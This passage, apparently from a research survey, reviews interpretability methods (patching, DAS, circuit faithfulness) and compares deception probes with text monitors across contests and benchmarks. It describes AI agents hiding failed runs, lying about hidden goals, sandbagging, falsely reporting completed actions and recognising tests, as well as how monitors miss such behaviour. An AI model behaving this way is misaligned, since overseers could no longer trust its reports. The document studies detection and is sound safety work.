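The correct answer to both sentences is "Mary", but she comes first in one and second in the other. If the component carries the information "answer with the second name", the patched model should say "John", which is wrong for both sentences. That answer would be hard to explain unless the patch transferred the position.

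An interchange intervention adds an explicit hypothesis, written as a short algorithm such as "note whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of sentence pairs on which the two then give the same answer.

Researchers often don't know where in the activation to look. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a direction *v*, of length 1, so that swapping along it produces the answer the algorithm predicts:

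h_patched = h_original + [(h_source − h_original) · v] v

For larger mechanisms, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly performs the task. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. A common version is

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model)

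A circuit that perfectly reproduces the behaviour of the model it is meant to explain scores 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 348%, which means it favoured the expected answer far more strongly than the model did.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can produce the right answer by the wrong route. Their toy network copies a number *x* from input to output through three hidden units:

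h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose someone patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 on h₁ and by 0 on h₂, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A perfect patch would give the same output, but here h₃ hasn't changed. The direction correlates with the input through h₁ and affects the output through h₂, a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

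Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They trained one direction in an MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer in the task. They trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers, at a point where the position signal should be present.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
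|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the MLP-style check discards | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP layer, the model did slightly better at the task, but patching one direction within the layer removed nearly half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they present it as a success. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers, because at least 2,304 of this layer's 3,072 dimensions have no influence on its output.

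### The reply, and a later explanation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same check to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. They removed the part that can't affect the output and patched along the rest. The output rose only from 1 to 1.8, so by that check the correct direction would count as illusory too.

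That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we scale it back up to length 1, as the original code does, the patch gives the full 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The check therefore can't separate good from bad directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, and base their argument on real models, where the two routes run through different components.

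Wu and colleagues make a better argument about GPT-2. Intervening on the direction in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a logit difference can halve without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect this large would together flip the answer.

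The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues want one that predicts and controls the model's behaviour. An explanation based on a dormant pathway can do that, but it isn't enough for a developer who wants to say how the model normally produces its answers.

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz explained why patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. On one benchmark, the median score for DAS, which learns such directions, was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In one movie-review example, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did, so the rest of the activation must have moved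 it in the opposite direction by about twice the whole activation's effect.

The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so it selects directions of this kind. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. As a reference, they recommend patching the whole activation at the same place, since that involves no training. This reference is easy to compute, but it isn't a test for illusions, because even the successful direction in the table above had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

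### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

A related mistake is to infer from a successful edit that the edited component held the information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference with causal tracing, a form of patching. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore most of it supposedly hold the fact.

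Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and then edited the model's weights, one layer at a time, to make it state something false instead. At the layer the editing method uses by default, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

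Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact is stored at the edited layer. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can activate a dormant pathway whether or not the fact is stored there. Similarly, a developer who makes a model more honest by adding an "honesty direction" has a useful way to control the model, but hasn't shown that the model's own lies depend on that direction.

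### Faithfulness depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into a faithfulness score, including what to substitute for an ablated activation and whether to ablate components or the connections between them. Seven earlier studies had all chosen differently. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in method often altered a published circuit's score significantly.

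Some of this is unavoidable, because the ablation partly defines the task. Suppose the substitute activations come from "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They contain no information about which name is repeated, but they still indicate that a name should come next. The circuit therefore doesn't have to compute that itself, as it would if the substitute activations were zeros.

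*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices change the conclusion. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, using the task with the two names, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how widely the work was spread, like one a company might file with a regulator. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributed it to the late ones.

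Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Much of the rest came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the method's results agreed more than chance would predict. The results cover one small model and one task, and over half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four metrics. Still, this is the most studied circuit in any language model, and an auditor who repeated the analysis with other reasonable settings could easily contradict the developer.

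### Two pathways, one behaviour

Suppose an agent leaves a failed run out of its report, and two pathways drive the omission, though either one alone would be enough. Pathway A represents that the reader won't check. Pathway B is a habit, learned in training, of reporting only successes.

| Intervention | Does the agent leave out the failed run? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Ablate A | Yes |
| Ablate B | Yes |
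| Ablate both | No |
| Patch A alone into an honest run | Yes |
| Patch B alone into an honest run | Yes |

A behaviour is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. If A and B are each sufficient, someone who ablates only A will conclude that A doesn't matter. Someone who keeps A and ablates B will conclude that A is the whole mechanism, and a colleague can reach the same conclusion about B by ablating A. The mechanism is then non-identifiable, because the evidence fits both explanations.

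Non-identifiability can also arise without redundant pathways, for instance when many probes fit the same labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the permitted explanations in the case of probes, and using more varied interventions in the case of overdetermination. In the example, the last three rows of the table reveal both pathways. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

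Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100%.

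Some of these explanations probably differ only slightly, but preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four, so the counts for toy networks may exaggerate the problem in language models, where nobody can do the same exhaustive search.

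Interchange interventions also provide weaker evidence if the researcher can choose any way of describing the activations. DAS normally rotates the activation, swaps some coordinates and rotates it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with a flexible reversible network. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. In experiments, they also reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

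Testing the map on names it was not trained on, or restricting it to be linear, makes this much less likely. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, apparently because it had memorised the training names. Rotations, which are linear, came close to perfect IIA only once the language model had learned the task. Using only linear maps is reasonable if models encode the relevant information linearly, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that there was no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence of non-linear encoding for some concepts, and see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

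### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. A circuit that always did better than the model would fail.
- Independence: after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
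- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one, which the researchers add at random for comparison.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
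| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed were still much better than chance. The circuit for names was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. A circuit can also fail even when the investigator understands the mechanism perfectly. In the example of the agent's report, pathway A alone would fail independence because B still does the job, and A and B together would fail minimality because only one of them is needed, so no circuit could pass all three tests. For a safety case, the independence test is probably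 the most useful because it can reveal a second pathway.

### Which claims need an intervention

A barometer predicts storms even though moving its needle doesn't bring rain. A developer who claims that a probe flags most deceptive reports, of the kinds in its test set, is likewise making a claim about prediction, and needs to show that the probe is accurate on new cases. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and have little or no effect on what the model does. Such an activation might still work well for monitoring, though it would be a poor explanation of the model's behaviour.

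To support the claim that an agent left out a run because it expected nobody to check, the developer has to change that expectation inside the model and see whether the agent's report changes. The test scenarios must not have been used to find the direction that represents the expectation. The developer should report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the result. To claim that a model can't deceive because its deception direction was removed, the developer also has to rule out every other pathway that could produce deception.

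Some claims about monitors depend on mechanism less obviously. In Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case, certain features being inactive counts as evidence that the model has no harmful plan. The developer has few or no real harmful plans on which to test that inference, so it has to argue from the mechanism. But a harmful plan that ran through a second pathway could leave those features inactive.

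## Comparisons with simple baselines

A metric can pass all of these tests and still add nothing to what a developer already knows. For example, a second model might catch the same lies by reading the transcript. Researchers check for this by giving the same task to a baseline, a method that is simpler or needs fewer resources. In interpretability research, the baseline has often performed better.

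### Autoencoders against plain probes

In sparse probing, a probe reads a few of an autoencoder's latents instead of the whole activation. The autoencoder loses some of the information in the activation, which puts the probe at a disadvantage, but researchers hoped the probe would make up for this by generalising better. If one latent represented harmful intent, a probe that read only that latent would be less likely to learn accidental features of its training data.

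In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with baseline methods under difficult conditions where they expected the autoencoders' concepts to help. The autoencoders did better than the baselines on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of baselines did not consistently improve results. The second comparison is more useful because a developer who already has the baselines wants to know what an autoencoder would add.

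Autoencoders also seemed good at identifying spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, until Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly finding a promising result, searching hard for a strong baseline, and seeing the advantage disappear. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, and a researcher with the same hope who stopped at the first weak baseline would have published a positive result.

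Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to monitoring. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Probes that used autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. The team then gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority because of this result and parallel work.

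### What losing to a baseline means

Samuel Marks of Anthropic questioned how much this result showed about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not produce a classifier that generalises better. In his view, the experiment mainly tested the separate idea that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that several other applications had also failed. He would have been content with an autoencoder that came a close second, but he thought a large gap suggested that it had not found the right concept, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

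Marks thinks a strong baseline should persuade people that the task was easier than it looked, so success at it was weaker evidence for the complicated method. He thinks the baseline should also persuade them that tasks on which interpretability beats everything else are rarer than they thought. He would count even a linear probe as a non-interpretability baseline if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found.

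Marks expects interpretability to help most where no available data separates the behaviour people want from the behaviour they fear. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. If the two agree in all the training examples, nobody can train a probe to tell them apart. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. One of Marks's own examples had also become less convincing. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder latents to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

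*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight the team learned little from this, because nobody could say how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would let them do. By the end of 2025 the team had switched to judging its work on a "proxy task", an objective task on which success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It also advocates "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before designing anything new.

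In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda noted in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

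A safety case needs evidence that the metric it relies on already does something useful. One critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that demanding practical benefits steers people away from important discoveries. That is a reasonable worry about research strategy, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to rely on a metric now.

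### What a probe adds to a reader of the transcript

For monitoring, the natural baseline is a language model that reads the transcript. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed judging a deception probe by how much it improves on this baseline:

black-to-white boost = (score of a monitor with text and the probe's output) − (score of a monitor with text alone)

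They describe the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

The most accurate probe may not be the one that adds the most to a text monitor. Suppose a text monitor catches 70 of 100 deceptive responses. Probe A catches 80, but the text monitor already caught 68 of those, so it adds 12. Probe B catches only 45, but the text monitor caught just 20 of those, so it adds 25. Probe B is much worse on its own but about twice as useful to a developer who already has the text monitor. The engineers also have to keep false alarms constant in this comparison, because flagging everything that either detector flags will catch more deceptive responses simply by flagging more responses.

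### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran a month-long lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest, with $50,000 in prizes. Nineteen teams submitted detectors. Detectors on the black-box track could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model as a judge. Detectors on the white-box track could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The suspects came from three model families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some were ordinary models, and others had extra training that changed how they lied.

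EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, published an account with scores on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text-only judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best probe overall | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI's text-only method | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's white-box method | 0.987 | 0.903 |

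Before the contest began, the organisers' judge had almost solved Iris but was close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI's text-only method shows that the Notus text contained useful evidence of lying, but someone who compared a good probe with the organisers' judge would have concluded that there was hardly any.

That method used the trusted judge in four steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a plain list of factual claims. Last, it decided twice whether the reply was deceptive, with the order of the two options reversed the second time. Much of the improvement on Notus therefore came from prompting a small model better.

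Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, examples, tools or training. It confounds a comparison when researchers put more of this effort into one monitor than another, because the difference in effort can look like a difference in what the monitors are able to detect. For example, a probe may look valuable only because researchers compared it with a poorly prompted text monitor.

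White-box access raised EleutherAI's average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. The team that overtook it on the last day scored about 0.95 on the black-box track and 0.97 on the white-box track, a similar gap. Little of EleutherAI's small gain came from an activation probe. Its main addition was to show the suspect model its own conversation as if someone else had written it, ask whether the final reply was honest, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". EleutherAI used one linear probe, and only on transcripts that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check. On Notus, the white-box version did slightly worse than the text-only version for one of the three families.

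After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on 28 varied datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it gave lies significantly *lower* scores than honest replies, in the statistical sense. An inverted probe like this is worse for a safety case than a random one, because the developer would be reassured by exactly the responses that should cause concern, and wouldn't know to reverse the scores without labelled lies of that kind.

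These results are EleutherAI's own account of its contest entry. The organisers allowed a submission every 30 minutes, and EleutherAI tried around 290 detector variants over the month, so its validation scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The final ranking on hidden test data was not yet available when EleutherAI wrote its account. EleutherAI also acknowledges that the contest may have favoured text-based methods. Many of the lies in the development data were about checkable facts, such as a claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water.

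In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then gave all 120 the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the rest, and the transcripts contain no other clues. Three judge models still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judge could answer each question separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to guess what Gemma knows.

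Judges can catch lies about trivia by checking them against known facts, but this doesn't work for lies about the model itself. When EleutherAI tested denials that couldn't be checked against outside facts, the judges did no better than chance. A text monitor's success on a set of factual lies is therefore little evidence that it would notice an agent lying about its own goals.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

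*AuditBench* compares text-based and white-box tools on a broader task. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent chats with a model, uses whatever extra tool it has, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools let the agent choose the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue raw text outside any conversation. When the agent had to operate these tools itself, its success rate barely changed (34.5% to 35.0%). When an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, higher than with any white-box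 tool.

The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered average success by three to four percentage points. Steering the models towards "honesty" had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those instead.

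The ranking also depends on the agent. In one case an autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which should have been a strong clue that the model was writing its test answers directly into its code. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had the raw-text tool without an auxiliary model, it never used the tool. The results show how well these tools worked with this agent, but they can't show that activations contain less information than text, because a better investigator might get more out of both kinds of tool. A safety case that cites an audit also depends on a particular investigator with particular tools.

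The best tool improved on chat alone by only 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. All the main results come from versions of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Probes trained on 163,016 transcripts

*Telling FIBS* has the best evidence so far that probes can add something. Its researchers, at the safety organisation FAR.AI, suspected that earlier probes were trained on too few kinds of lie. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half with knowing falsehoods and half without. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or false reply, to material from existing datasets. Whether the reply is false can be determined from the transcript, sometimes with the help of a well-known fact, so the same labels work for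 any model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

The study trained four designs of probe, from simple linear ones to a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. Its monitoring method pauses the agent after each action and appends a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The method then records the probe's score with the answer "No." inserted, does the same with "Yes.", and takes the difference.

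They tested the probes on agents that were doing ordinary tasks, some of which also had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On SHADE-Arena, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. On BashArena, a larger set of programming and system-administration tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The table compares one of the probes with Claude Haiku 5.5 on BashArena, where recall is the share of steps caught after the side task began, at a false positive rate of 1%:

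| Agent | Haiku: AUROC | Haiku: recall | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 35% | 0.980 | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 51% | 0.972 | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 48% | 0.991 | 92% |

In the first row, the AUROCs are almost equal, but the probe catches twice as many steps. The probe has about three million parameters, while Kimi K3, another text monitor in the study, has 2.8 trillion. To save money, the researchers ran the separate text monitors on only about a quarter of the BashArena steps, whereas the probes scored every step.

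However, the comparison favoured the probes in two ways. First, the agents' secret instructions were in their system prompts, which the text monitors could not see, while the probes read activations from a model that had those instructions in its context. The probes might do worse on a model that had developed a harmful goal in training, because its context would contain no such instructions. Second, the text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning. The researchers chose this restriction because they expect written reasoning to become less informative, but a developer who can still read it needs a comparison with a monitor that also reads it.

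The probes also had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried three follow-up questions and reported BashArena results for the one that mentioned a "hidden side task". For the Qwen agent, that question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the question used on SHADE-Arena. The winning probe's AUROC was only 0.004 higher than that of the Haiku text monitor, so it would have been lower with the other question. No probe design was best everywhere. On SHADE-Arena, the one in the table caught 73% of side-task steps by the Qwen agent but only 29% of those by Nemotron-3 Ultra, where the linear probes caught 46%.

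Refusals also prevented a proper test of some of the strongest text monitors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 16% of the Qwen agent's steps on SHADE-Arena, and the researchers counted each refusal as the highest level of suspicion. Because it refused nearly 5% of the harmless steps, its false positive rate could not be brought down to 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had few requests blocked on SHADE-Arena, narrowly beat the best probe there at catching Kimi K3's side tasks (65.1% against 64.5%). A developer that could run its own monitor without refusals might get quite different results.

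### Denials that look the same

A more direct way to show that activations contain information missing from the text is to test cases where the text doesn't reveal the answer. *Telling FIBS* does this with models trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. Two models give the same denial of the same goal, but only one has that goal. After the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the honest answer, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

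The comparison involves two models, so the probe could have responded to some other difference between them. A second test used a single model, trained to promote a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs to enterprise customers but not to free users. The prompts differed only in a line stating the type of customer. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials about Bird Labs to enterprise customers, which were lies, and 2% of those to free users. This is good evidence that the probe was not just reacting to the topic. The topic may have had some effect, since even for free users these denials tended to score higher than denials of unrelated goals (AUROC 0.75).

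The researchers then tested eight such models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, by comparing each model's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of other goals. As a simple baseline, they also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much more probability it gave to "No" than to "Yes". This requires access to the model's output probabilities, but no probe or training data.

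| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Model's own yes/no | Activation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
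| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The median is 0.91 for both the probe and the yes/no question. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe catches a median of 40% of lies and the question 39%. So the activations do contain information that the text lacks, but on these models the probe was no better overall than asking the model and checking how confident its answer was. The probe did beat this baseline at monitoring agents. Self-report can also be fragile. When EleutherAI had models judge their own conversations as if another model had written them, the method was highly effective for a Qwen model but not for Gemma or Nemotron.

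The maths model's results are hard to interpret. The FAR.AI researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they put an example of the model's deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, which supports their explanation. But without the example, the activation reader and the yes/no question both did better than the probe, so the probe may also have missed something that was there.

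### Why Cooney and colleagues found less

In June 2026, four months before *Telling FIBS* came out, Cooney and colleagues reported that probes did badly on these models. Their new probe read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie in the last message?" The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on the trained models. A detector that reads the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

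To find out why, they also prompted a model, rather than training it, to hide its belief about the user's gender. Their new probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably made the lies harder to detect. The older probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even on the prompted version.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold, and they set theirs on ordinary responses to everyday instructions. The AUROC of their new probe fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.75. But the FAR.AI probe still did much better in a fairly closely matched comparison by AUROC, with a median of 0.94 on the seven shared types of model.

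The FAR.AI researchers attribute between 0.09 and 0.21 of the 0.19 difference to the probe's design, depending on which layer they use for the simpler probe. Any remainder could come from the training data, the questions or other differences they did not separate. In this comparison, both probes had the model's reasoning in their context, and both teams kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the hidden goal. Part of each score could therefore come from traces of this written confession. The FAR.AI results without the reasoning, in the table above, avoid this problem.

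The newer results suggest that Cooney and colleagues' findings reflect the limits of their probes more than the limits of activations. They give less support to the strong claim that a developer could use a probe to rule out a hidden goal. A detector can't support that claim if, at a false positive rate of 2%, it misses more than half of the lies on most of the models tested.

### Making the comparison fair

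A developer who wants credit for a probe in a safety case has to show that it beats, or adds to, a baseline that somebody has tried to make strong. In practice this involves five things:

1. Equal tuning. If the engineers choose among four probes and three questions, they should try a similar number of prompts and models for the text monitor. They should make all these choices on separate data and run the final test once.

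2. Equal information, or a clear account of the difference. The text monitor should normally see the reasoning, tool outputs and logs that the developer would have in deployment. If the test hides some of these to imitate a future model, the developer should report results both with and without them.

3. Good elicitation on both sides. One check is to plot each monitor's score against the effort spent on it. If the text monitor is still improving when the engineers stop, they can't say that the remaining gap comes from what the activations contain. It also helps to hire someone who gets paid only if the text monitor wins.

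4. Cost. A fair comparison gives each method the same budget, including the cost of reviewing its false alarms. A probe that merely matches a text monitor may still be worth using if the developer could otherwise afford to check only a quarter of the agent's actions. The claim is then about coverage, and the developer should say so.

5. Separate results for cases that the text settles and cases that it doesn't. If most of the test lies contradict a well-known fact, an average over all of them will mostly measure fact-checking.

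For the fifth item, the developer has to build cases in which the visible text is the same but the truth differs. *Telling FIBS* did this with hidden goals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an earlier article from the same organisation, describes another kind of case that an average could hide. The researchers trained a model that gave accurate safety judgements on almost everything but always approved its own transcripts when they contained help with bioweapons. A linear probe has no loyalties that could cause this error. The article also concedes that probes may generalise less well than text monitors, because a language model can apply broad knowledge of the world to new situations, while a probe has learned only from its training data.

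In the example of the coding agent that leaves a failed run out of its report, the logs show whether the run happened. A text monitor with access to the logs should catch the omission, so a probe that also catches it adds little. The logs don't show whether the agent left the run out to mislead its reader or because it misunderstood what to include. A probe could add most by distinguishing these two cases, but the developer will also have the most trouble finding reliably labeled examples of them.

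## False alarms, thresholds and rare events

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe has a usable threshold, even if the probe beats every baseline. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false reports by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

The agents in this benchmark do everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a supposed compliance notice or a tool that returns errors. A judge model compares what each agent told the user with the record of what it did. One agent used up its quota of queries, deleted no emails, and reported deleting all the eligible ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on Gemini's runs by having another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process the transcripts and applying the probe to that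 model's activations. The probe could therefore pick up signs of a false report, but not Gemini's intent.

### How a detector can score 0.99 and catch nothing

AUROC has a second, equivalent definition. If someone plots recall against the false positive rate *f* for every possible threshold, AUROC is the area under the curve:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ recall(f) df

AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. A detector that caught nothing below a false positive rate of 1% and everything above it would score 0.99. If the developer could tolerate a rate of only 0.001%, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99999 could catch nothing at that rate. Most of the average comes from thresholds that no company would use, which is how two monitors in *Telling FIBS* could have almost the same AUROC when one caught twice as many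 steps as the other.

Choosing a probe by AUROC can mean choosing the worse alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a model would refuse a request, then retrained it to do well at low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This doesn't show that such retraining reliably helps, because Gao had already looked at the test results and a similar attempt at 5% made recall much worse.

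### The probe that caught 95% to 99%

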